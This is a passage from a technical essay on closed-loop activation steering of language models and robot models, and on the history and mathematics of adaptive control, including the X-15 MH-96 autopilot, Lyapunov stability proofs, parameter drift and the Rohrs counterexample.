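Text quality differed much more. In one test, Gemma 2 2B answered 200 everyday instructions while being steered against toxicity, and a language model compared each answer with the unsteered one. Fully steered answers won 43% of the comparisons, and answers under CLABS with half the tokens steered won 56%. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 with CLABS and 41.2 with full steering. A second judge gave similar win rates.

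Some of this improvement comes from steering fewer tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback by comparing four ways of choosing which half of the tokens to steer. Random choice reduced the toxicity score by 0.12, the integral term alone by 0.15, the proportional term alone by 0.21 and both terms together by 0.24. The proportional term, which responds to the current reading, therefore accounts for most of the gain over random choice. Adding memory through the integral term reduced the score by a further 0.03, with a spread of 0.02 across three runs. A simpler rule from the same paper, which steers whenever the current reading is below a threshold, matched or slightly beat CLABS on most win rates, though CLABS kept perplexity a little lower.

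These outputs were at most 64 tokens long in the comparison of terms and 256 in the instruction test. That is long enough to reveal a swing that grows by a third at every token, but a swing that grew by 1% per token would only about double in 64 tokens and could go unnoticed.

### Integral windup

Limiting the push can cause a fault called integral windup. If an error remains when the push reaches its limit, an ordinary integral keeps growing even though the push can't increase any further. Once the error reverses, the integral has to shrink by that excess before the push can weaken.

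*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) simulates integral windup in a building whose heating is off from 22:00 to 06:00 while its controller stays on with a target of 21 °C. The integral grows all night, so when the heating restarts, the controller holds the valve fully open for too long and the room overheats. Switching the controller off along with the heating prevents this, and so does back-calculation, which *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) describes for an underwater vehicle. In back-calculation, the controller measures the gap between the output it commanded and the output the machine delivered, and reduces the input to the integral in proportion.

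CLABS has less need of such a device. With β = 0.2, an old error loses half its weight in about three tokens, so any surplus soon fades. This fast decay is also why an offset remains.

### A controller for long-winded reasoning

Bharadwaj (2025), in *Adaptive Activation Steering for Efficient LLM Reasoning via Closed-Loop PID Control*, uses feedback to shorten the reasoning that some models write before they answer. A small classifier looks at chunks of 24 tokens and estimates the probability that the current chunk is redundant. The target is 0.5. Bharadwaj reverses the sign of the error, so a positive e means too much redundancy. With the published gains, the equations are

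I ← I + 0.001e, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

D = 0.001 × (e − previous e)

α ← α + 0.05e + I + D, kept between 0 and 0.4,

where α is the steering strength. PID controllers like the one that Nguyen and colleagues apply across layers compute each push afresh from the three terms. This one adds them to the previous strength. The proportional term therefore accumulates as an integral would, and the integral term accumulates twice over.

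The printed algorithm runs these lines only when e is above a margin of 0.2. Bharadwaj includes the margin to avoid reacting to noise in the classifier, which is a common remedy, but it also excludes every negative error. Each update adds more than 0.01 through the proportional term, the integral term I can never be negative, and the derivative term D can subtract at most 0.0003. As printed, α therefore rises at every update and never falls. If the redundancy disappears, the updates stop and α stays at its last value.

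At a constant error of 0.3, the steering strength α reaches its limit of 0.4 at the 22nd update, having been about 0.385 after the 21st. Each update adds 0.015 from the proportional term, plus an integral term that starts at 0.0003 and grows by 0.0003 each time. These figures are calculated from the printed gains; Bharadwaj does not report measuring them. The algorithm updates α at every token, so α would reach its limit 22 tokens after steering begins. However, the accompanying text describes the strength as changing per chunk. In that case, a single 60-token steering window would allow only two or three updates, and α would stay below 0.1.

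Without the margin, the equations let the strength fall, but the integral term I can still wind up. After 100 updates at an error of 0.3, I would be 0.03. If the error then switched to −0.3, the strength would stay at its limit for another 50 updates, because I would still outweigh the proportional term. Bharadwaj caps I at 0.2 to prevent windup, but that is more than 13 times the proportional term at this error, so the cap is far too high to help. The short steering window probably gives better protection.

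The printed steering formula also has the wrong sign. The paper defines v as the average redundant activation minus the average useful one, and then adds αv. That would push the model towards redundancy, which would raise the error and strengthen the push until it reached its limit. Since the outputs got shorter, the code that produced the results presumably used the opposite sign.

Bharadwaj tested the method on 77 school mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.6%, and the average output shrank from 1,026 tokens to 790. The accuracy gain is three problems, 69 correct instead of 66, which could easily be due to chance. The reduction in tokens is more substantial, but the test does not establish that feedback caused it, because Bharadwaj compared the controller only with the unsteered model, not with steering of constant strength. The method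 also makes the model's choice of words less random as steering gets stronger, which could itself have affected the output length. Bharadwaj presents the result as a small proof of concept.

### Steering a robot over a whole task

A limit on steering strength protects the model only if it is below the strength at which the model's behaviour breaks down. For text, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* places that point where the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or its output hardly depends on the prompt. A feedback loop can do little at that point because the model has stopped responding to most of its input.

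Robot models offer a clear measure of breakdown, because the robot either completes its task or fails. CTRL-STEER, the method in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, sets the activations of ten neurons linked to motion. Its PID controller sets all ten to the same value, capped at 20, based on the error in the gripper's height or speed. The study compares this controller with constant values and with a second controller trained separately for each task with reinforcement learning.

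Without steering, the model OpenVLA completed 71.37% of the simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. Under PID control, it completed 71% when steered toward greater height and 72.5% when steered toward greater speed. A constant steering value of 20 reduced success to 27.37% for height and 1.8% for speed.

Based on these figures, feedback appears to avoid the damage of strong steering, but a controller can also avoid damage by hardly steering. The table gives averages over LIBERO's four groups of tasks for the speed experiment, which had a setpoint of 30 cm/s.

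| Steering | Mean speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant, 5 | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Constant, 10 | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, 20 | 12.3 | 1.8% |
| PID | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 76.1% |

On LIBERO, PID control barely changed the mean speed, which stayed below half the setpoint. Mean speed is an imperfect measure because the robot has to stop to grasp things, but a measure restricted to fast movement did not rise either. A weak constant push did about as well on both measures, so there is little evidence on LIBERO that feedback is better than a well-chosen constant. The evidence is stronger on a second benchmark, BridgeData V2, where PID control raised the mean speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 45.8%. A constant value of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s but cut the success rate to 14.9%.

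The published settings also seem inconsistent with the reported success rate. The proportional gain is 4, so a speed just 5 cm/s below the setpoint would produce the maximum value of 20. At a typical speed of 14 cm/s, the controller would be at its limit almost all the time and should do about as much harm as the constant value of 20. Its 72.5% success rate suggests that its output was smaller. If the software measured speed in metres per second, for example, the shortfall at 14 cm/s would give a proportional push of only 0.64, which would also explain why the robot barely sped up. A record of the controller's output at each step would show whether it reached the limit.

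## Controllers that retune themselves and the proof behind them

A fixed-rule loop works only while its gain suits the system it controls. CLABS, for example, would start to oscillate if steered tokens moved the reading several times further than its designer assumed. Aircraft engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s, because an aircraft's response to its controls changes during flight. They developed controllers that adjust their own gain.

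### Why one gain was not enough

An aircraft's tail surfaces turn it more strongly at higher dynamic pressure. This is the pressure of the oncoming air, and it rises with air density and the square of the speed. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew at more than six times the speed of sound and as high as 108 km. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), dynamic pressure on its flights ranged from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals.

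No single gain suits such a range. A gain that halves the error at every step in thin air increases it by half at every step in air dense enough to make the aircraft respond five times as strongly.

The conventional remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers calculate a suitable gain for each combination of speed and altitude, and the controller looks up the right one in flight. This requires reliable air measurements and a good aerodynamic model of the aircraft. Engineers hoped a self-tuning controller would need neither. After Air Force studies in 1956 found the idea feasible, engineers tested early versions on F-94 and F-101 jets. Those jets covered too narrow a range of conditions to test the idea fully, so the X-15 program took it up.

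### The MIT rule

One of the first general recipes for self-tuning came from engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. The designer writes a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands as the real aircraft should. If m is the model's output and y is the aircraft's, the error is e = m − y. The controller multiplies the pilot's command r by an adjustable gain θ, and the MIT rule changes θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error:

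dθ/dt = −γ × ∂(e²/2)/∂θ = γe × ∂y/∂θ.

This is gradient descent, which also trains neural networks. The adaptation gain γ sets how fast θ moves. The derivative ∂y/∂θ is the change in the aircraft's output per unit change in θ. The controller cannot calculate this derivative exactly because it depends on the unknown plant. But if the reference model has the same dynamics as the plant, the derivative is proportional to m, and the rule becomes dθ/dt = γem, with the constant of proportionality absorbed into γ.

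The derivative assumes that θ changes and then stays put long enough for the output to settle. If θ moves as fast as the plant responds, the present error reflects an old value of θ, and the rule corrects a mistake that it has already partly corrected. A second-order plant, one that responds with two lags, shows the result:

y″ + a₁y′ + a₂y = bθr.

The primes are rates of change, and a₁ and a₂ describe how quickly the plant settles. For a constant command, once the reference model has settled, differentiating this equation and inserting the MIT rule gives

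y‴ + a₁y″ + a₂y′ = γbrm(m − y).

Standard stability tests show that y settles only if γbrm is less than a₁a₂. Because m is proportional to the command r, γbrm equals the adaptation gain γ times the square of the command, or signal power, times a constant. The product a₁a₂ is a fixed property of the plant.

With a₁, a₂ and b all equal to 1 and a model that settles at m = r, the loop is stable when γr² < 1. At γ = 0.1, it is stable for commands up to about 3.2. At a command of 4, it oscillates, and the swings nearly double with every cycle. A controller could therefore pass every test with small commands and fail on a large one with the same settings.

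If the plant has only one lag, the MIT rule is stable at any adaptation speed for a constant command, so a designer who overlooked the second lag would see no danger in a large γ. The usual precaution is to adapt much more slowly than the plant responds, which is called separation of time scales. Steering loops could easily break this rule. In the looped language model described earlier, an added direction affected the output for about 32 tokens, so a controller that revised its gain substantially at every token would be adapting faster than the plant settles. This is an inference from the mathematics, not a measurement on a steered model.

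### The autopilot on the third X-15

Only one of the three X-15 aircraft, X-15-3, carried an adaptive autopilot, the MH-96 made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. The MH-96 also used a reference model but set its gain by a simpler method than the MIT rule. The designers wanted the highest gain that the aircraft could tolerate, since a high gain makes the aircraft follow the model closely regardless of air conditions.

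A circuit called the gain changer raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of instability. At that point, the control system began a small, steady oscillation, known as a limit cycle, at a frequency above the aircraft's natural motion but below that of its structure. The gain changer measured the size of this oscillation and kept it below a preset level. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstruct its input as

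|filtered control output| − threshold.

The filter passes only frequencies at which the loop is likely to become unstable. A positive value lowers the gain, and a negative value raises it.

The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and November 1967. Pilots rated the aircraft that carried it about as highly as the two with conventional fixed-gain systems in most phases of flight, and higher in thin air, particularly during re-entry. According to NASA, both systems damped oscillations well enough in denser air that pilots didn't notice a difference. During re-entry, the MH-96's higher gain removed oscillations before the heavy deceleration began, while the fixed-gain aircraft were often still oscillating when it did.

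Engineers also altered the simulated aircraft's aerodynamics until no pilot could fly it without assistance. With the MH-96 near its intended gain, handling remained acceptable. In flight, only two lasting faults affected the MH-96's performance, and the pilot noticed just one of them.

However, the gain often strayed from its intended value. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements produced signals that resembled the limit cycle, so the gain fell when the pilot might have needed it most. Slack in the mechanical linkages kept the gain high, because small movements of the autopilot's motors did not reach the control surfaces and no oscillation appeared. When a larger disturbance took up the slack, the loop closed with too much gain and shook the pilot's controls. Engineers found this problem on a ground simulator and nearly eliminated the shaking by slowing the motors and making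 the gain changer cut the gain faster. Gains above the stability limit still occurred during re-entry.

Saturation was more dangerous. On two flights, the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll after the autopilot commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could. Large, slow signals filled the available electrical range and hid the oscillation that the gain changer was built to detect, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a pitch command that used all their movement left none for roll.

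### The flight of 15 November 1967

The last flight of X-15-3 killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) describes the sequence from launch to break-up, which took less than five minutes.

One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc in the thin air, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had flown before, but only at lower altitudes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Adams took direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft above the atmosphere, apparently forgetting to disengage the MH-96. He was also using an attitude display in an unusual mode and probably misread it.

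At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the emergency to arcing and the failure to test the experiment's equipment for high altitude, not to the MH-96 adaptive controller. They conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground controllers had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the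 destruction of the aircraft to loads from the limit cycle, and judge that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known.

NASA (2015) reports that engineers understood the oscillation with describing functions, an older, approximate pencil-and-paper method for predicting limit cycles. Jeb Orr, who worked on the investigation, warns that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it. A simulation covers only the cases someone runs, while describing functions show which combinations of gain and amplitude can sustain an oscillation.

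Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger share of the blame. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced the heading drift, the dive and the limit cycle, though not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the simulated flight with the same fault. They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, but their evidence is much narrower. The 80% figure is an assumption, and a better autopilot would not have corrected the warning lights, the misread display or the decision to continue the mission.

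### Later flights and factory controllers

Adaptive control returned to full-size aircraft only occasionally. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues list tests on an F-16 and a modified F-15. By the mid-2000s, these tests had shown that adaptation could make a damaged or faulty aircraft safer. It was still difficult to prove in advance that such a controller would always behave correctly, so the team began its own F-18 tests with a very simple design that had essentially one adjustable setting each for pitch and roll.

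The largest vehicle to fly with an adaptive controller is probably NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for the Artemis Moon missions. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a design that keeps a conventional gain-scheduled controller and multiplies its output by one adjustable factor. The factor rises if the rocket follows its commands sluggishly. It falls if the control signal contains fast oscillations, an idea borrowed from the X-15. Otherwise it returns to 1.

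Unlike the MH-96, the design does not search for the edge of instability. The early version also kept the factor between 0.5 and 2, matching the safety margins engineers already required of the conventional controller. Before the rocket flew, an F/A-18 imitated its motion on more than 100 test trajectories. On the first launch, in November 2022, the adaptive part worked as intended. Because the flight stayed within expectations and the factor is designed to change little under normal conditions, the launch is good evidence that the addition does no harm, but weaker evidence that the controller could save a rocket in trouble. VanZwieten and colleagues name three rockets, lost between 1994 and 1998 after modelling errors, that such a controller might have saved.

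Self-tuning controllers have a much longer record of routine success in industry. Paper mills and ship autopilots were using them by the 1970s, and manufacturers have sold industrial PID controllers with automatic tuning since the 1980s. When an operator starts the tuning function, the controller makes the plant oscillate gently for a few cycles, calculates suitable gains from the size and period of the oscillation, and holds those gains fixed until someone starts the function again. It finds the stability limit by experiment, as the MH-96 did, but then backs away from the limit and stops adapting, so a later fault cannot push the gain upwards.

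### A proof on one variable

In the 1960s, engineers began to derive update rules from stability proofs, so that the rule would come with a guarantee. The method is easiest to follow on a plant with one variable:

dx/dt = x + u + d

u = −kx

dk/dt = x².

Here x is the deviation from the setpoint, u is the push, d is an outside disturbance, and k is the gain that the controller adjusts. Without a push, any deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. If d is zero, the first two equations combine into dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so any constant gain above 1 brings x to zero. The controller does not need that threshold as an input, because the update raises the gain whenever x differs from zero.

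The proof uses a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. One finds a quantity V that cannot be negative, rather like energy, and shows that it never increases. For this loop, a suitable choice is

V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2.

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x(dx/dt) + (k − 2)(dk/dt) = (1 − k)x² + (k − 2)x² = −x².

The terms containing k cancel because the update rule is dk/dt = x². A designer using Lyapunov's method chooses V first and then finds an update rule that makes the unknown terms cancel. The number 2 appears only in the proof, not in the controller, and any constant above 1 would work in its place.

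Since V never increases, neither x nor k can grow without limit. Since V cannot fall below zero, the total of x² over all time is at most the starting value of V. If the deviation x kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, it would stay near that size for some minimum time on each return, because x changes at a limited rate, and the total would eventually exceed this bound. The deviation must therefore go to zero.

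### What the proof allows

The guarantee is weaker than it may appear. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for k shows that, as the loop runs,

x² + (k − 1)² = R²,

where R is a constant fixed by the starting values. On a graph with the gain on one axis and the deviation on the other, the loop therefore follows an arc of a circle. The deviation reaches its largest size, R, as the gain passes 1, and the gain finally settles at 1 + R. The table gives the results for a gain that starts at zero.

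| Starting deviation | Largest deviation | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 2.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 11.05 |

The final gain depends on where the loop started, not on how much gain the plant requires. Any gain above 1 would be enough, but after a large initial deviation the gain settles at 11, and it can never decrease because x² is never negative. A steady gain also does not show that the controller has learned anything accurate about the plant.

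The temporary deviation can also be large. In the first row, it grows tenfold before the loop brings it under control. A starting deviation of 0.01 would grow a hundredfold, to almost exactly 1, because a small deviation raises the gain too slowly to stop the growth early. Starting closer to the setpoint mainly delays the peak, from about 3 units of time to 5.3.

Slower adaptation makes this worse. If the update is dk/dt = γx² with γ = 0.01, a deviation of 0.1 grows to about 10 before it falls. Separation of time scales protects the MIT rule against lag, but it has this drawback when the plant is unstable without control. Adaptation must be slow enough for the plant's lags but fast enough to limit the deviation's growth, and for some plants there may be no speed that comfortably meets both requirements.

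Larger adaptive systems have similar gaps in their guarantees. In *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018) explain that the tracking error goes to zero for any command, but the controller's settings reach their correct values only if the signals stay varied enough, a condition called persistence of excitation. They prove that even then, the errors can shrink arbitrarily slowly from some distant starting points. Such a proof also does not ensure that the system stays bounded under disturbances. Annaswamy and Lavretsky, who both worked on this analysis, had also helped to design the simulated replacement for the MH-96. Its designers called the replacement "provably correct", which is accurate only within the conditions of the proof.

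### The assumptions in a steering loop

For a steered language model, x would be the amount by which a trait, such as politeness, exceeds its setpoint, k would be the steering gain, and the error signal would be −x. The scalar example is a pessimistic model of a conversation because its deviation grows by itself. The readings that Lu and colleagues tracked mostly followed the latest user message, so a trait may often return to normal without steering. The update would still raise the gain after every departure from the setpoint, even when no increase was needed.

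The proof also depends on several conditions, each of which has a counterpart in steering.

| What the proof assumes | What it would mean for steering |
|---|---|
| The plant has the structure of the equation | The next deviation depends only on the current one and the push, in fixed proportions |
| The sign of the response is known | Adding the vector always strengthens the trait |
| There is no disturbance | New topics, documents and user messages do not move the trait |
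| There is no unmodelled lag | The full effect of a push appears at once |
| The measurement is truthful | The probe reading matches the trait in the text |
| The push has no limit | The software never has to cap the steering strength |

Language models do not meet the first condition if, as Eshraghi and colleagues argue, steering affects some tokens more than others. Hanson and colleagues state a related requirement for aircraft, that the push must be able to cancel the unknown part of the plant and that this part must change slowly compared with the aircraft's motion. In their simulator, when the unknown part did not fit that form or the pilot made rapid commands, their simplest controller could not remove the error and kept adapting. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the loop became unstable. Hanson and colleagues then added terms that slowed the adaptation during large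 motions and suppressed the excess. A steering controller might over-adapt in the same way if it treated an error the vector could not correct as an error in its gain.

The controller fails fastest when its correction has the wrong sign. If the push in the scalar example adds to the deviation instead of opposing it, then dx/dt = (1 + k)x. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1 because the deviation keeps raising the gain, which in turn increases the deviation. Bharadwaj's printed steering formula contains this kind of sign error, and a badly chosen vector could have the same effect on some prompts. A cap on strength would stop the growth but leave the model steered in the wrong direction at the maximum strength allowed.

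Lag matters even when a vector acts immediately, because a loop across tokens can correct the model only once per token. In a step-by-step version of the scalar example, each new deviation is (2 − k) times the last, and the gain then rises by the square of the last deviation. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the deviations are 1, 2, 2, −6, 42 and −1,806. From the same starting values, the continuous loop peaks at 1.41 and settles. The step version fails because a gain above 3 makes the deviation change sign and grow at each step, and the update then raises the gain again. If both the deviation and the gain change only a tenth as much per token, the loop settles with a gain of about 2.6. The continuous proof is therefore a reasonable guide only if little changes from one token to the next.

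The guarantee also fails if the push is limited. If u cannot exceed 1 in size, any deviation above 1 keeps growing, and the gain rises with it to no effect. In their X-15 design, Dydek and colleagues handle known limits by estimating the part of the error caused by saturation and leaving it out of the update. Steering software could do the same because its cap is known, but this would only stop the gain from rising needlessly and would not restore control.

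The X-15 also shows why the controller needs an accurate measurement, since its gain changer raised the gain when saturation hid the oscillation. Even with an accurate measurement, a small constant disturbance d keeps x from staying at zero. Every deviation, positive or negative, adds to k, so the gain keeps rising even while the deviation looks negligible.

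## Parameter drift

With a small constant disturbance d, the scalar example becomes dx/dt = x − kx + d, with dk/dt = x², and the gain k grows for as long as the loop runs. This parameter drift is easy to miss because the deviation x shrinks as the gain rises.

### A constant disturbance

The stability proof relied on the quantity V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2 never increasing. With a disturbance, its rate of change becomes

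dV/dt = −x² + xd.

Suppose d is 0.1. V still falls while x is above 0.1, but it rises once x is between 0 and 0.1, and the proof then no longer shows that the gain is bounded.

After the first few units of time, the gain changes so slowly that x has time to settle where dx/dt is zero, at x = d/(k − 1). Putting this into the update gives dk/dt = d²/(k − 1)², and solving that equation gives

(k − 1)³ ≈ 3d²t = 0.03t.

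The starting values add a constant to the right-hand side, which soon stops mattering.

| Time | Gain | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 15.4 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 0.003 |

The deviation more than halves with every tenfold increase in time, so an operator who watched only the deviation would think the controller kept improving.

The gain can drift even when the plant is stable. If the deviation dies away without control, so that dx/dt = −x − kx + d, the same steps give (k + 1)³ ≈ 1 + 0.03t, and the gain still reaches 13.4 after 100,000 time units. This matters for language models because their readings often return to normal without steering.

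### Disturbances that change or fade

The settled-deviation formula is an approximation, but exact solutions show the same growth. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, apply the same update to the plant dx/dt = u + d, with a disturbance that gradually approaches 3. The solution is

x = (1 + t)^(−1/3), k = 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3.

After 999 time units the deviation is 0.1 and the gain is 27. After about a million, the deviation is 0.01 and the gain is 297. The controller brings x to zero, as intended, but Berger and colleagues call it impracticable because no real device can supply an unlimited gain.

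Drift can continue even if the disturbance itself fades to zero. Petros Ioannou and Jing Sun's textbook on robust adaptive control gives a case that fits the scalar example exactly:

d = 5(1 + t)^(−1/5) − (1 + t)^(−2/5) − 0.4(1 + t)^(−7/5)

x = (1 + t)^(−2/5)

k = 5(1 + t)^(1/5).

Readers can check it by substitution. The square of x is (1 + t)^(−4/5), which is also the rate of change of k. By about t = 100,000, the disturbance falls from 3.6 to 0.49 and the deviation x from 1 to 0.01, while the gain k rises from 5 to 50, and all three trends continue forever.

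The disturbance in this case fades very slowly, and a faster one would be harmless. Since xd is never more than x²/2 + d²/2, the equation for V implies

dV/dt ≤ −x²/2 + d²/2.

V can therefore rise by at most half the total of d² over all time. If that total is finite, the gain stays bounded. For a disturbance of 1/(1 + t), the total of d² is 1, so V can rise by at most 0.5. A single shock that ends cannot cause endless drift, however large it is, but a tiny constant disturbance can.

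### Why a high gain becomes unstable

A high gain does no harm in the scalar example as written, but real actuators respond late, which limits how high the gain can be. Suppose the push passes through two lags that the designer left out of the model. Each has a time constant of 0.1, meaning that its output closes about 63% of the gap to its input in 0.1 time units.

With the gain held fixed, the loop's patterns of deviation grow or shrink at rates s that satisfy

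(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0.

Multiplying out gives

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

The Routh test shows, without solving the equation, whether every pattern dies out. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the product of the two middle coefficients must exceed the product of the outer two. Here 0.19 × 0.8 must exceed 0.01(k − 1), so k must be below 16.2. It must also be above 1 to keep the last coefficient positive. At k = 16.2, the loop oscillates steadily, about once every 0.7 time units.

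With a constant disturbance of 0.1, the gain reaches 16.2 when 0.03t is about 15.2³, or after roughly 117,000 time units. This time is approximate because the formula leaves out the starting transient and treats x as always settled. The instability becomes visible somewhat later, because the gain takes about another 2,300 time units to reach 16.3, and even there a swing grows by only about 1% per time unit.

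Large swings raise x², which makes the gain rise faster. This update can never lower the gain, so the loop does not recover. With an update rule that can lower the gain, the same crossing may produce a temporary burst instead.

For other constant disturbances, the crossing time is about 1,170/d², so halving the disturbance makes the loop last four times as long. At the end of a trial of 10,000 time units with d = 0.1, the deviation would be shrinking and the gain would be less than half the limit, so engineers would have little reason to suspect a fault.

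### The counterexample from MIT

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that broad classes of adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the controlled system's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between the control input and the output, was known exactly, and that there was no persistent disturbance. Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at MIT tested what happened when these two assumptions failed. They concluded in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani et al., 1982) that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence" in a practical design.

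Other researchers found errors in the first simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, and the instability remained. The example has three parts, written here with the same s as above:

- The plant as the designer understands it is 2/(s + 1), a single lag with a time constant of one second.
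- The unmodelled part is 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a fast, well-damped response that settles in a fraction of a second.
- The reference model is 3/(s + 3), a single lag three times as fast as the plant's.

The push is u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the command and y the measured output. The controller adjusts k_r and k_y, each in proportion to the error times the signal it multiplies. Without the unmodelled part, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would match the reference model exactly. With that part included, the Routh test shows that the loop is stable only if a fixed k_y stays above about −17.0. At that limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The plant responds half a cycle late at this frequency, so a correction reinforces the error.

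In one 20-second simulation, the command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t and there was no disturbance. The output's swings and the settings grew steadily until the loop became violently unstable. At that point, the settings were still well within the range where the loop would have been stable if they had stopped changing. The loop stayed stable with the command 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, which was slightly larger but about half as fast.

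In another simulation, the command was a constant 2, and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t entered the measured output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation while k_y drifted, and after several hundred seconds the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3, with a command of zero, had the same effect more slowly. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varied inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, as it does in the scalar example.

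The settings drift because the update multiplies the measured output by the error. A disturbance in the output also appears in the error, so the product contains the disturbance squared. The square of a sine wave averages one half, even though the wave itself averages zero. If the output and the error oscillate in phase with an amplitude of 0.1, their product averages 0.005. At the adaptation gain of 1 that Rohrs and colleagues used, the setting would then move by 0.005 per second, or 18 per hour. A bounded disturbance can therefore change the settings without bound, which is why they say the update contains an operator with infinite gain.

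### Åström's and Anderson's replies

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the journal version of the 1983 report under the same title, followed by a commentary from Karl Johan Åström, an adaptive control researcher. Åström accepted that the instability occurred but thought that infinite gain did not explain every aspect of it. In his account, a constant command carries too little information because it can determine only one setting, while the controller adjusts two.

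In the example, the output equals a constant command whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. The pair 1.5 and −1 satisfies this, but so does the pair 17.5 and −17, which lies at the edge of instability. The average output stays correct along this line of settings, so nothing returns the settings to their earlier values. The squared disturbance pushes k_y towards stronger feedback, and k_r changes with it to keep the average output correct. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because the multiplication causes the drift and the uninformative command allows it.

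A sinusoidal command carries enough information to determine two settings, but the experiment at 16.1 radians per second still failed. Åström argued that the information must also come at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate. At 16.1 radians per second the unmodelled part of the system dominates, so the controller was fitting a simple model to behaviour it could not describe.

The stability proofs required the controlled plant never to lag by more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency. Almost any unmodelled lag violates this condition, but it was sufficient for stability, not necessary. Brian Anderson, another leading theorist, was among those who looked for weaker conditions. Rohrs and colleagues credit him with the idea that sufficiently varied inputs make the ideal loop's errors shrink exponentially, so the loop can tolerate some disturbance and some modelling error.

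They replied that the room might be extremely small. They added that the inputs that destabilised their loop met the usual definition of sufficient variety, so variety alone could not prevent the instability. But their conclusion had softened since 1982, and they now accepted the existing algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability with "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

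Rohrs and colleagues were right that the proofs gave no protection under conditions every real machine meets. Åström's explanation is more useful to a designer because the controller can check how informative the command is. A designer who cannot choose the command can monitor it, add small test signals, or stop adaptation when the command carries too little information. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Factory controllers that tune themselves during a deliberate test and then hold their gains fixed follow much the same rule.

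### Which signals cause drift

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, turned the argument about frequencies into a test. Suppose that one setting is off by θ. The update multiplies a signal φ by the error that θ causes, and the plant's response H shapes that error. If θ changes slowly, its average rate of change is

−γθ × average of [φ × Hφ],

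where γ is the adaptation gain and Hφ is the signal after it has passed through H. If the average in brackets is positive, θ shrinks. If it is negative, the update moves the setting further from its correct value.

For a signal made of several sine waves, each wave contributes half its squared amplitude times the real part of H at its frequency. The real part is positive when the response lags by less than a quarter of a cycle and negative when it lags by between one quarter and three quarters of a cycle. A long enough lag therefore reverses the apparent relationship between the signal and the error, and the controller adjusts its parameters in the wrong direction.

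If the response H consists of two lags of 0.1 time units each, their combined lag reaches a quarter of a cycle at 10 radians per time unit. The real part of H is 0.48 at 5 radians per time unit and −0.12 at 20. For a signal that combines a wave of amplitude 1 at the lower frequency with a wave of amplitude a at the higher one, the setting converges when 0.48 is greater than 0.12a², so the faster wave's amplitude must be less than twice the slower wave's. With several settings, the average becomes a matrix, and all its eigenvalues must have positive real parts for the settings to converge.

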